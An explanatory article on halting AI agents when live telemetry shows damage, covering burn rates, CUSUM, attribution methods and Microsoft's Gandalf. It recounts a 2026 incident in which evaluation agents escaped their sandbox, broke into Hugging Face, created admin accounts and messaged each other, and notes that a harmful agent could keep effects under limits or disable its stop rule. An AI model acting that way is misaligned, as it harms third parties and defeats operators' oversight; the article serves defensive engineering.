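# Stopping AI agents when live telemetry shows damage to the systems they act on

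## What a damage-based stop condition is

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on other systems through tools, over many steps. Some agents now have write access to live software, so they can edit a configuration file, restart a server or redirect traffic. A damage-based stop condition is a rule, fixed in advance, that halts the agent when measurements of the affected systems show that it is harming them. The measurements come from telemetry, which is the request counts, errors, response times and logs that running software emits. Most of the methods come from reliability engineering, where engineers have long used telemetry to catch their own bad changes. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running services, ranks change as the number one source of outages. This applies to agents with write access because their work consists of making changes.

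### The control loop

The stop condition is checked in a loop. The agent acts on a system, which emits telemetry that reflects what the agent did. A rule that runs outside the agent compares the telemetry with a limit. If the measurement crosses the limit, an enforcement point (a component that can cut off the agent's access) halts the agent. Otherwise, the agent continues and the comparison repeats.

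The stop condition needs to be outside the agent's control. If the agent can edit the rule, mute the alarm or write to the telemetry, one mistaken step could both cause damage and disable the stop. Enforcement also needs to be outside its control, for example by revoking the agent's credentials, because a message asking the agent to stop works only if it complies. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe a separate gateway that Google places between its agents and its production systems, from which human operators can pause every agent action at once.

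Most of this loop already exists for ordinary configuration changes. AWS's *Monitoring deployments for automatic rollback* describes AppConfig, which deploys new configuration while monitoring alarms the operator has chosen, typically on errors or response times. If an alarm fires during the rollout, AppConfig restores the previous version. It does the same if an alarm has too little data to give a reading, which seems right, since a bad change can also break the monitoring. But AppConfig does not roll back if someone has disabled the alarm's actions, so an agent with permission to run the single command that disables them can prevent the rollback.

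AppConfig's rollback also leaves out the last step of the loop, because it reverses the edit but doesn't stop the editor from submitting it again. A human engineer would probably notice the rollback and investigate, but an agent might retry the same edit or a slight variation. A stop condition therefore has to halt the agent, whether or not anything reverses the edit.

### A checkout service, and the vocabulary

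Suppose an online shop's checkout service handles 200 requests a second, and an agent has permission to edit its configuration. Normally 0.05% of requests fail, or one every ten seconds. The agent then shortens the time the service waits for the payment provider, and the error rate rises to 2%, or four failed requests a second. Nothing has crashed and 98% of requests still succeed, but the edit is plainly doing damage. A damage-based stop condition has to specify how to measure that damage and what to compare it with.

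A stop condition can compare the service's current measurements with its steady state, the measured range within which it counts as working normally. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a short manifesto for engineers who break systems on purpose to find weaknesses, defines steady state by a system's measurable output, such as throughput, error rates and response times, rather than its internal attributes. A range is more useful than a single figure because failures arrive unevenly. In five minutes, the checkout service receives 60,000 requests and about 30 fail, but that count usually varies between 20 and 40 by chance alone. After the edit, about 1,200 fail.

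Steady state describes how the service behaves, while a service level objective (SLO) sets how well it must behave. The checkout service's SLO is that 99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days. Google recommends measuring service levels as a ratio of good events to all events. The error budget, which is the amount of failure the SLO permits, is then 100% minus the target, or 0.1% here. At 200 requests a second, the service receives 518.4 million requests in 30 days, so the budget is 518,400 failures, and normal operation uses half of it.

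The burn rate says how fast the budget is going:

burn rate = observed error rate ÷ error rate that the SLO permits

After the edit, the checkout service's burn rate is 2% ÷ 0.1% = 20. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* lists how long the error budget lasts under the same objective, which is 30 days at a burn rate of 1, three days at 10, and 43 minutes at 1,000, when every request fails. Each time is 30 days divided by the burn rate, so at 20 the month's budget lasts 36 hours. An advantage of burn rate over the raw error rate is that it takes the objective into account. For a service that promises only 99%, the same 2% of errors is a burn rate of 2, and the budget lasts 15 days.

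| Checkout service | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.05% | 2% |
| Failed requests per minute | 6 | 240 |
| Burn rate | 0.5 | 20 |
| Time to use a full 30-day budget | 60 days | 36 hours |

These figures assume that the edit reaches all of the service's traffic. An operator can often shrink an action's blast radius, which is the set of services, data or users it can harm. If the new configuration first applies to 5% of traffic, it touches 10 requests a second, and the faulty edit causes 12 failures a minute instead of 240. However, the error rate for the whole service then rises only to about 0.15%. A rule based on the overall rate would have a much smaller increase to detect, so the operator would do better to measure that 5% separately.

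A stop condition can fail by halting an agent that is doing no harm (a false stop) or by never firing while the agent does harm (a missed stop). Google judges alerts by two corresponding measures, precision, which is the share of alerts that pointed to a significant event, and recall, which is the share of significant events that produced an alert. Suppose an agent makes 20 harmful edits in a year and the stop condition fires 25 times, 18 of them on harmful edits. The seven false stops bring precision down to 72% (18 of 25), and the two missed stops bring recall down to 90% (18 of 20).

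A good alerting rule does not automatically make a good stop condition, however, because a stop condition also needs some way of tying the damage to the agent. Suppose the payment provider has an outage and 2% of checkouts fail while the agent is only reading logs. An alert should fire, because an engineer needs to know, but halting the agent would be a false stop. Missed stops are also easy to produce. One of the rules that Google works through, and later improves on, fires when the burn rate over an hour exceeds 36. On its own, it would never fire on the checkout edit, which would use up the budget in a day and a half.

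Somebody has to write all of this down before the agent starts work. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper about robots and other AI systems with bodies, has a list that transfers to software with little change. For each condition the operator should specify the assumption being checked, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. For the checkout service, a first attempt might read as follows:

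- Assumption: the agent's edits leave customers able to pay.
- Signal: the share of checkout requests that fail, updated every ten seconds.
- Threshold: a burn rate somewhere between 0.5 and 20, with the exact figure a matter for statistics.
- Response: revoke the agent's write access within one minute of the threshold being crossed.
- Authority: the engineer on call.

The deadline is probably the easiest entry to overlook. As the paper points out, detecting an anomaly is useless if the response comes too late to intervene safely. The paper also calls for a statement of what happens when the monitor itself fails, for example because of stale data or a service interruption. One option is to treat missing data as an alarm, as AppConfig does.

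### Other rules with the same names

Engineers use "tripwire" and "circuit breaker" for several different mechanisms, and a product that advertises one of them may not measure damage at all.

One of these mechanisms is a monitor that checks the agent's own inputs, outputs or reasoning. In OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, a guardrail is a function that checks the user's input, the agent's output or a tool call. A failed check triggers a "tripwire" that halts the run. The example in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* is a customer-support agent that stops when a second model classifies the user's message as a request for help with maths homework.

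The checkout edit would pass such a check because the syntax is valid, the agent has permission to edit the file, and shortening a waiting time is an ordinary change. The configuration tool's report of success would pass too. The evidence of harm is in the checkout service's error counts, which this guardrail does not examine.

The main advantage of guardrails is that a check before the tool runs can prevent the harm altogether, although OpenAI notes that an input guardrail set to run in parallel with the agent may trip after the agent has already used its tools. OpenAI's toolkit can also pause a run until a person approves a sensitive action, such as cancelling an order. An operator would reasonably want both these checks and a damage-based stop, since they fail in different ways. The distinction doesn't depend on where the code sits, so a guardrail that queried the checkout error rate after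 every edit and halted the run at a limit would be a damage-based stop condition.

The ordinary software circuit breaker is easier to confuse with a damage-based stop because it measures errors in another system. *Circuit Breaker* (2014) explains the pattern, which the engineer Michael Nygard popularised. A program wraps its calls to a remote service in an object that counts failures. After a set number of failures, five in the worked example, the breaker "opens", and further calls return an error at once without reaching the service. After a pause, the breaker lets a trial call through and closes again if the call succeeds. This keeps the caller from tying up its resources waiting for replies that never come, and takes some load off the struggling service.

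AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* applies the pattern to agents. It suggests, for example, blocking a tool when 50% of calls to it fail within 60 seconds or five in a row time out, then testing it again after 30 seconds. AWS calls this the most effective single control against cascading failure, in which one broken component makes those that depend on it fail. AWS may well be right, but cascading failure is a different problem from an agent doing damage.

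In the checkout case, the agent uses a tool that edits the configuration. Every call to the tool succeeds, so its error rate is zero and the cutoff doesn't trip, even as customers' payments fail. Applying the cutoff to the checkout service would not help much either, because it trips at 50% errors, which corresponds to a burn rate of 500, and the edit produces a burn rate of 20. The response to a tripped cutoff is also wrong for this case. AWS recommends that an agent that loses a tool try a second tool, then a reduced mode of operation, then a handover to a person. That is sensible when the tool is at fault, but an agent that is itself at fault could use the second tool to continue the damage.

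Confusingly, Papapanagiotou and colleagues also use the term "agentic circuit breakers" to mean automatic cutoffs that, alongside limits on how often an agent may act, prevent runaway loops and excessive resource use. These breakers do restrain the agent, but it can still break a checkout service with one edit, well within any such limit. Circuit breakers differ in which system's errors they count and whose actions they block, so both are worth checking for any given breaker.

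"Tripwire" also has an older meaning in AI safety. According to a summary published by IEET, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in *Superintelligence* (2014) for tests that shut down an AI project if the AI tries to escape containment, gains abilities too quickly, or shows suspicious changes in its internal processing. These tripwires examine the AI itself, so they are closer to the agent monitor than to the damage-based stop. Bostrom thought an advanced AI might subvert them and impatient developers might undermine them.

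### The appeal and the price

The main advantage of measuring damage is that nobody needs to know why the agent acted as it did. It might have misread the documentation, obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, or pursued some goal of its own. In each case, errors rise to 2% and the same rule fires. The rule doesn't require access to the agent's reasoning, and the operator doesn't have to rewrite it when switching models. It can also catch a harmful edit that looked harmless to every reviewer. Chaos engineers test systems in a similar way, checking that a system works rather than how it works.

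A damage-based stop condition seems to need no insight into an agent's intentions to detect damage, but it detects only damage that the chosen measurements register. Intentions probably still affect how well it protects a system, because an agent that wanted to do harm could try to keep each effect under the limit, while one that blunders will not look for gaps in the telemetry.

A damage-based stop condition can't prevent all harm, whatever its threshold, because it has nothing to measure until the affected system has begun to degrade. For the checkout service, 240 requests fail in each minute before the halt, 234 more than usual. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* similarly calls for "an allowance for some short-term negative impact". But engineers choose the fault in a chaos experiment and contain its effects as far as they can, whereas an agent's mistake is unplanned and its reach is limited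 only by the agent's permissions.

Whether it is acceptable to wait for some damage before stopping the agent depends on the kind of harm. Most customers whose payment fails can try again a few minutes later, and the shop can estimate what it lost. But if the agent deletes the order database, the deletion may be complete before the first failed request appears in the telemetry, and stopping the agent then does not restore the orders.

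## Choosing the signals and tracing a change to the agent

The best signals for a stop condition are those closest to the harm. For the checkout service, the harm is that customers can't pay, and a busy processor is several steps removed from that. The table ranks four kinds of signal by closeness.

| Signal | Damage it catches | How soon | What moves it innocently |
|---|---|---|---|
| User outcomes: successful checkouts, response times | A broken or slow service | Seconds to minutes on a busy service | An outage at the payment provider, a traffic peak, a bot trying stolen cards |
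| Data integrity: row counts, checksums, orders reconciled against payments | Lost, duplicated or corrupted records | At the next check, which may be a minute or a night away | A scheduled clean-up, a payment that settles late, a planned change of format |
| Service internals: queue lengths, processor load, memory | Approaching overload, memory leaks | Seconds, sometimes before customers notice | Ordinary traffic, backups, a legitimate batch job |
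| Cost: cloud spending, paid calls to other services | Runaway loops, servers nobody needs | Often hours, because billing data arrives late | A sale, a price change, planned growth |

The fastest signals are less direct evidence of damage. Processor load changes within seconds, but it also changes whenever an agent starts a legitimate batch job. An operator could halt the agent automatically when either user outcomes or data integrity worsens, and alert an engineer when system internals or cost look abnormal. Extreme values of internals or cost, such as a thousand new servers in an hour, could also trigger an automatic halt.

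User outcomes need more than one measurement. When the agent shortened the wait for the payment provider, the slowest requests began to fail early instead of finishing late. Response times would improve while the error rate rose, so a rule based on response times alone would miss the damage. The error rate would miss an edit that made the service take payments without recording the orders, because every request would still succeed. Only checking payments against orders would reveal that fault.

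The choice of summary also matters for response times, because a mean can hide long delays for a minority of requests. Suppose every checkout takes 200 milliseconds, and the agent adds a cache that cuts this to 150 milliseconds for 97% of them but raises it to 1,800 for the other 3%. The mean is then 0.97 × 150 + 0.03 × 1,800 = 199.5 milliseconds, slightly lower than before. The 99th percentile, which is the time within which 99% of requests finish, rises from 200 to 1,800 milliseconds. At 200 requests a second, 360 customers a minute wait 1.8 seconds.

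Percentiles can miss faults too. If 0.5% of requests hang for 30 seconds and the rest still take 200 milliseconds, the 99th percentile stays at 200 milliseconds, while the mean rises to 349. The share of requests that take longer than a fixed limit, such as one second, shows both faults, at 3% for the earlier one and 0.5% for this one.

An operator with several signals has to combine them. Kayenta, a release-testing tool from Google and Netflix, combines metrics chosen by the user into one score (SiliconANGLE, 2018). But an aggregate score can hide one terrible signal among nine healthy ones. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) addressed this problem with a monitor that keeps a separate running total for each group of signals and uses the highest total to trigger the alarm. Most of the monitor's advantage over simpler detectors came from that choice.

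### Signals from the agent's own run

Dubey's monitor measures the agent's run, not the systems the agent acts on. It learns from healthy runs alone to predict each step from what the agent wrote, how uncertain the model was about its words, and which tools it called. It raises an alarm when the prediction errors build up. Dubey tested it on 2,823 runs, many with deliberately injected faults. One set of runs was also used to compare it with a judge, a second language model that reads the agent's work and decides whether something has gone wrong.

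The judge and the monitor missed different faults. The judge caught all 21 cases of goal drift, in which the agent wanders from its task, but only 18% of cases of context corruption, in which the agent receives damaged content. The monitor caught every case of context corruption in that set, but on other sets it caught at most 20% of the cases where the agent received the wrong document. Anyone using run signals would want both methods, though some faults will still go undetected.

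False alarms are the bigger obstacle to halting an agent on such evidence. The monitor flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs, or 17%. On the same runs, Dubey tried exact checks, which use the tool results an agent received to recompute the total it reports. These caught 60% of failures, against the monitor's 54%, and flagged no healthy runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised the share of failures caught to 96%. This is a good argument for using exact checks wherever the right answer can be computed, as when reconciling orders against payments.

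The monitor also needs recalibration whenever the operator switches models. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and moved it to another, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and did little better than chance at picking out the failed ones. Dubey's agents were mostly small models doing research and office-style tasks, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a monitor would catch an agent breaking a live service.

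Run signals do have two advantages. They can appear early, in some of Dubey's runs one step after the fault began, and the operator already knows which agent produced them. With an error rate, the operator has to work out the cause.

### Three ways to trace the damage

The simplest method is to compare the service before and after the agent's change. If the agent edits the checkout configuration at 14:00, and the error rate is 0.05% in the ten minutes before and 2% in the ten minutes after, the edit appears to have caused the increase. But this comparison also attributes to the agent the effects of anything else that happened around 14:00. If another team deployed a new payment page at 13:58, or a second agent changed the database at 14:01, the two error rates aren't enough to determine which change caused the increase.

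A traffic peak causes the same problem. Suppose the edit is harmless, but a sale starts at 14:00 and the extra load raises the error rate to 0.3%. Under a before-and-after rule, this sixfold increase would count against the edit. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a weekly version at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Customers may create more virtual machines on weekdays, so failures rise then and fall at weekends, whatever anyone deploys.

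A concurrent control group lets the operator distinguish most peaks from damage caused by the agent. The operator applies the agent's edit to 5% of the servers and compares their error rate with that of another 5% without the edit over the same minutes. The sale raises errors in both groups. Both show 0.3% if the edit is harmless, but the edited servers show 2.25% if it adds its usual 1.95 percentage points. If a rule checks the gap every few seconds, the operator needs a sequential test to decide how large a gap justifies a halt.

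Comparison with the control group becomes unreliable when the other cause affects the two groups unequally. The peak might begin in the region where the edited servers are. Another deployment might reach servers in the same order as the agent's edit, or a second agent might use the same 5% for its own trial. Choosing servers at random, and separately for each change, greatly reduces this problem. Some servers then receive only the first agent's edit, some only the second's, some both and some neither. If errors appear only on the servers with both, the edits conflict, and reversing either one would end the damage.

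Damage can also spread to the control group. If the edit opens too many connections to a shared database, the untouched servers slow down as well, and the difference between the groups shrinks. A before-and-after comparison would still show the slowdown, so it helps to use both comparisons. An edit to the database itself, or to the shop's domain name, affects every customer at once, leaving no control group.

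The remaining method is a change log that records every write with its time, its target and the identity that made it. When errors rise, the operator looks up which writes reached the checkout service shortly before. This works only if each agent has its own identity, preferably a new one for each run. If an agent uses an engineer's account, its edits will look like the engineer's. If it asks a deployment system to make the change, the change will appear under that system's identity unless the log also records the original requester.

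A log narrows the possible causes of damage but does not establish which one is responsible. If two agents write within the same minute, the log contains both writes. If another team's deployment system doesn't report to the log, the agent's write can be the only candidate listed, even when a deployment caused the damage. Traffic peaks, such as those during a sale, aren't logged either, so attributing damage to the latest write would mean stopping whichever agent acted last before the peak.

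### Gandalf: one bad rollout among hundreds

Microsoft built a system called Gandalf that uses all three methods to stop bad software rollouts in Azure. Azure had more than 300 deployments a day, and about 45% of its server clusters received several in one day. Li and colleagues report that Gandalf analysed more than 20 terabytes of data daily, covering over 2,000 types of fault.

Gandalf first looks for unusual faults. It groups error messages into types, forecasts how often each type should occur from the past 30 days, and flags a count more than four standard deviations from the forecast. It then looks for a rollout to blame. A fault on a machine counts towards every recent rollout that reached the machine before the fault, and against every rollout that arrived soon after it, because a rollout can't cause a fault that was already there. Each rollout receives a score:

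score = Σ wᵢ × log((Pᵢ − B + 1) ÷ (B + 1))

Here B is the number of faults in the 72 hours before the rollout, and Pᵢ is the number in each of four windows after it, which cover the first hour, the first 24 hours, the first 72 hours and the whole period since. The windows have weights wᵢ of 8, 4, 2 and 1 respectively, and a window counts only if its Pᵢ exceeds B. Suppose there are no faults in the 72 hours before a rollout and 40 in the first hour after it. With natural logarithms, the score is 15 × log 41, or about 56. If the same machines had already had 19 faults in the 72 hours before the rollout, the score would be 1.4. If there were no earlier faults but all 40 came on the second or third day, only the two longest windows would count, and the score would be about 11.

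Several rollouts often reach the same machines within hours, so timing alone would still implicate many that did not cause the fault. Gandalf therefore also computes what share of the machines with the fault had received the rollout, and rules that rollout out if the share is below 80%. Machines without the rollout serve as a rough control group. Gandalf then attributes the fault to the remaining rollout with the highest score, after discounting older ones. A classifier trained on past cases decides whether enough machines and customers are affected to justify a stop. The fast version of the analysis takes about five minutes, and a slower one that looks back over 30 days takes about three hours.

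Li and colleagues report that Gandalf caught 155 critical failures, with 92.4% precision, in eight months of rollouts to the machines that host customers' software. They report 100% recall, meaning that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage. For the services that manage those machines, they report 94.9% precision and 99.8% recall. The 99.8% looks too high. Gandalf raised 39 incidents, two of which were false alarms, and missed two real problems, so it caught 37 of 39 bad rollouts, or about 95%. Counting the two misses against all 1,200 or so deployments, most of which were fine, gives roughly the published figure. A recall of 95% is still impressive, because Gandalf has to pick the one responsible rollout out of hundreds.

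Gandalf's errors offer lessons for tracing damage to an agent. It missed one bad rollout because the logs were incomplete and another because the faulty component reported only generic timeouts. In one case, an update had deleted an important folder without any immediate effect. When a later update touched the missing folder, faults appeared, and Gandalf wrongly attributed them to that update. Engineers also made mistakes. One team was sure that some failures were unrelated to its rollout, and the release manager overrode Gandalf's decision to stop. Gandalf flagged the rollout again at the next stage, and the team then found that the rollout was at fault.

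An operator could use much of Gandalf's approach by treating each agent edit as a small rollout, with a recorded time, place and author. The main difficulty is that Gandalf relies on changes that spread gradually across many machines, while an agent may make one edit that applies everywhere at once, or a dozen edits in the five minutes the analysis takes.

### When the evidence points to more than one agent

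Even with hindsight, it can be unclear whether an agent caused an incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events and marks the causal role as debatable in 113 of them, nearly a quarter. It can be unclear, for example, whether the agent acted or a person acted on what it wrote. The events are not a random sample, so the share may differ inside a company. But the cataloguers had months to judge them, while a decision to stop an agent has to be made in minutes, so the operator should settle in advance what happens when the evidence is mixed.

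Suppose two agents have edited the checkout service in the past ten minutes and, given the evidence, there is a 70% chance that agent A caused the errors and a 30% chance that agent B did. The response is to halt an agent and reverse its latest edit. If B was responsible but the operator halts only A, the errors continue for perhaps five more minutes before anyone can tell that nothing has improved. At 234 extra failures a minute, that is 1,170 failed requests. Because there is a 30% chance of this happening, halting A alone leads to about 350 more failed requests on average than halting both.

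Halting both briefly delays the work of the agent that didn't cause the damage, which seems clearly acceptable here. It would be less clear if B were halfway through moving a database, or if 500 agents were in scope. When the damage is slow, the operator can instead halt agents and reverse their edits one at a time. That takes longer, but a fall in the error rate then gives good evidence of which agent was responsible.

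A milder option is to remove the agents' write access but let them keep reading. A mistaken stop then disrupts less work, because the agents can still finish a diagnosis or report what they changed. This is probably the best default when the error rate is rising and either of two agents could be the cause. It is a poor choice if an agent may be copying customer records or passwords, because read access is enough to do that. Heavy reading can also slow a database for other users.

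Whichever option the operator picks, it should apply to every agent that can write to the affected service, and to any agent that shares credentials with one of them or can pass messages to one. The last group may be larger than the operator thinks.

### Damage on somebody else's system

In the cases so far, one operator has run both the agent and the damaged service, and can read both the error rate and the change log. In a July 2026 incident, the agents and the service had different operators. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment meant to be closed off from the internet, but the agents got out and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

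According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company found the intrusion by correlating signals in its security telemetry, using language models to separate real signals from daily noise. It closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It still did not know which model was behind the attack when it published this account on 16 July. A victim that can cut off access to its own machines can therefore stop an attack at the damaged system without attributing it.

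On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems led its staff to investigate their own agents. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the hostname of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI thus traced the attack to its own agents four days after the public disclosure and a week after the intrusion had ended.

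Hugging Face had a record of the damage and OpenAI had a record of its agents, and matching credentials eventually linked the two. The volume of activity probably made this harder. Fortune (2026) reports 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed. OpenAI's internal records were also weaker because many of its research agents had used one shared credential for the server that supplied their software packages. A log keyed to identity is also of limited use if agents can create new identities, and these agents had created their own administrator accounts, 22 of which OpenAI later removed.

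*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. Responders correctly traced it to the hacking evaluation, but no rule set in advance required them to halt the run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked the package server offline, the kind of damage that a service-health signal registers. OpenAI revoked credentials and blocked the routes it knew about, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way out.

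Hugging Face's defences also had no effect on agents working elsewhere. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that control over AI agents is divided among many actors, so stopping them at one point may leave the activity running at another. On 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended, OpenAI's agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, some of them using key material left by the earlier activity.

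An operator can't rely on victims to identify its agents, especially when the agents use stolen credentials and relay their traffic through other companies' services. The operator can keep its own record of outgoing requests somewhere the agents can't alter it, and compare that record with outside reports. It can also publish a contact for these reports and treat a credible report as grounds for halting the agents. Someone has to be available to read the reports at any hour. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

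Even after OpenAI knew the source, it was far from obvious how much to shut down. Redwood Research, which investigated the agents' behaviour, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had been exchanging messages even though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. OpenAI first stopped the hacking evaluation. By 23 July it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found one more version from the same family still running and shut that down too.

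## Setting the threshold

A low threshold catches small damage quickly but also halts many agents that are working properly. Raising it reduces these false stops, but it increases detection delay, which is the time from the first harm to the halt, and misses some harmful agents altogether. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* describes a similar tradeoff in alerts for engineers, where nobody can have perfect precision, perfect recall and instant detection at once.

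### Costs and base rates

Suppose agents run 10,000 sessions on the checkout service and 10 of them (0.1%) do harm. If the stop condition catches 90% of the harmful sessions and falsely halts 1% of the healthy ones, it makes 9 correct stops and about 100 false ones. Only about one stop in 12 is justified, because healthy sessions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1.

This could still be a good bargain. Suppose the operator regards a false stop, with its interrupted work and wasted engineering time, as about as bad as 500 failed checkouts. Without an automatic stop, an engineer takes 30 minutes to halt a harmful agent, and with one the harm lasts a minute. Each true stop then saves 29 minutes of damage at 234 extra failures a minute, or about 6,800 failures. The nine true stops save about 61,000 failures and the false stops cost the equivalent of 50,000, so the stop condition is only just worth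 having. The break-even point is:

affordable false-stop rate = (harmful sessions ÷ healthy sessions) × share caught × (saving per true stop ÷ cost per false stop)

Here that is (10 ÷ 9,990) × 0.9 × (6,800 ÷ 500), or about 1.2%.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar break-even rate for simulated robots, where a stop means resetting the scene and starting again. On one set of tasks, 14% of attempts failed. The monitor caught 88% of those failures, but on average more than halfway through the attempt, so each stop saved little time. To break even, it could halt no more than 1.01% of the successful attempts. The researchers had tuned it to halt 5%, and on new data it halted 7.25%, so running the robot without the monitor would have taken less time. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would have broken even at only about 3%.

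Those robots lost only time when they failed, whereas a broken checkout loses customers every minute, so an operator can tolerate more false stops for each harmful session. But harmful sessions are probably much rarer than failed robot attempts. The gap between 5% and 7.25% is also a reason to measure the false-stop rate on data not used to set the limit.

Interrupting a healthy agent can do more harm than delaying it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) had a second model watch agents at work and undo a step or issue a warning when it predicted failure. The second model predicted failure well, but one agent's success rate on a set of research questions fell from 64% to 38% because the interventions derailed runs that would have succeeded. They suggest a pilot of 50 tasks to count how many failing runs an intervention rescues and how many good ones it ruins.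 A pilot that small couldn't measure harm that occurs in one session in a thousand, but it would help an operator estimate the harm from a false stop.

### Burn-rate alerts

The simplest rule would fire whenever the error rate over the past ten minutes reaches the 0.1% that the SLO permits. Google points out that such a rule could fire 144 times a day on a service that still meets its objective. Google therefore sets thresholds by how much of the error budget an event uses. It suggests starting with a rule that pages an engineer when a service uses 2% of its 30-day budget in one hour. There are 720 hours in 30 days, so this is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 = 14.4. A second rule pages an engineer when the service uses 5% of the budget in six hours, a burn rate of 6. A third opens a ticket for the next working day when it uses 10% in three days, a burn rate of 1.

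Google pairs each window with another one-twelfth as long, so the one-hour rule also requires a burn rate above 14.4 over the past five minutes. With the short window, the alert clears about five minutes after the errors end, instead of up to an hour later. Google advises against the common alternative of waiting until the error rate has stayed high for a set time. If a service fails completely for five minutes in every ten, a rule that requires ten consecutive bad minutes never fires, although each outage uses almost 12% of the month's budget. An agent that breaks a service, reverts its edit and tries again could produce this pattern.

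On the checkout edit, the 14.4 rule fires after about 43 minutes. The past hour then includes 17 minutes at 0.05% and 43 minutes at 2%, which average 1.44%. By that time about 10,000 requests have failed, or 2% of the monthly budget, the share at which the rule is designed to fire.

A 43-minute delay may be reasonable for waking an engineer at night, but it is far too long for halting an agent, which could make dozens more edits in that time. A quick reset also matters less for a stop, because the agent stays halted until someone resumes it. The operator could use the five-minute window alone, which would trigger a stop after 3.6 minutes and about 860 failures. A shorter window would be faster, but it would contain too few failures to distinguish a small increase from chance.

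### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids choosing a window. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for quality control. It gives each request a score, which is the logarithm of how much likelier the outcome is under damage than in normal operation. To detect a rise from 0.05% to 2%, the scores are:

- Failed request: ln(2% ÷ 0.05%) = ln 40 = +3.69
- Successful request: ln(98% ÷ 99.95%) = −0.0197

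The monitor keeps a running total W and never lets it fall below zero:

W after this request = max(0, W before it + score)

The agent is halted when W reaches a limit b. In normal operation the average score is −0.018, so W stays near zero. After the edit the average is 0.02 × 3.69 − 0.98 × 0.0197 = +0.0545, so W climbs. This second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily damage can be told apart from normal operation in the data.

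Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of the field, give the two formulas needed to set the limit:

b = ln(average number of requests between false stops)

expected delay ≈ b ÷ average score after the damage

At 200 requests a second, one false stop per 30 days is one per 518.4 million requests, so the threshold is b = ln(518,400,000) = 20.07. The expected delay is 20.07 ÷ 0.0545, or about 370 requests, which takes just under two seconds. About seven requests fail instead of 10,000.

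*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the delay formula for a different use of CUSUM. Each request adds some evidence on average, and the tolerance for false alarms determines how much evidence must build up before CUSUM raises an alarm. When false alarms have to be very rare, no other rule can have a much shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM.

Six failures add 22.1 to W, so the total stays above 20.07 as long as there are no more than about 105 successes among them. The rule therefore fires on six failures within about 110 requests, or seven within about 300. Normally only one request in 2,000 fails. The limit is cautious, because the formula guarantees an average of at least 30 days between false alarms, but the average would be more than ten years if failures really were independent.

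Making false stops rarer adds little delay on a busy service. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the limit, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. Making false stops ten times rarer requires raising the limit by 2.3, which delays a stop by 42 requests, or a fifth of a second.

With a limit of 20.07, the chance of a false stop in a one-hour session is at most 720,000 ÷ 518,400,000, or 1 in 720. If all 10,000 sessions lasted an hour, there would be at most about 14 false stops instead of the 100 in the earlier calculation, which would avoid the equivalent of 43,000 failed requests. Cutting the delay from one minute to two seconds in the nine caught sessions would avoid only about 2,000. An operator with plenty of traffic should probably use it to reduce false stops before trying to remove the last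 few seconds of delay, especially since collecting telemetry may take longer than that.

CUSUM also requires the operator to choose a damaged error rate in advance. The table shows how three choices would perform, each with a limit of 20.07.

| Error rate the rule is tuned to detect | Delay when errors rise to 2% | Delay when errors only double, to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8 seconds | Weeks |
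| 0.5% | 2.4 seconds | Days |
| 0.1% | 7.5 seconds | 9 minutes |

It is better to tune the rule to the smallest damage that justifies a stop. This makes it only slightly slower to detect a large increase in errors, whereas a rule tuned to a large increase can barely detect a small one. For the checkout service, an error rate of 0.5% seems sensible, since a rate of 0.1% would still just meet the SLO. A rule tuned to 0.1% would also react to ordinary variation over the day.

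### Where the ideal figures fail

The two-second delay and the 30-day gap depend on the assumption that requests fail independently. Real failures come in bursts, because one network fault hits many customers and a customer whose card is rejected retries several times. If the checkout service's usual six failures a minute came in bursts of ten within a second, there would be one burst every 100 seconds, and each would push W past 20. The gap between false stops would shrink from at least 30 days to less than two minutes.

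Counting each customer at most once a minute deals with the retries but not the network fault. Xie and colleagues describe a more general fix, which scores each outcome by its probability given the outcomes just before it. A second failure soon after the first then adds less to W, but the method needs a good model of the bursts. A cruder fix is to raise the limit. With the rule tuned to 0.5%, each failure adds 2.3, so a limit of 60 tolerates bursts of up to 26 failures and still catches the 2% edit in about seven seconds.

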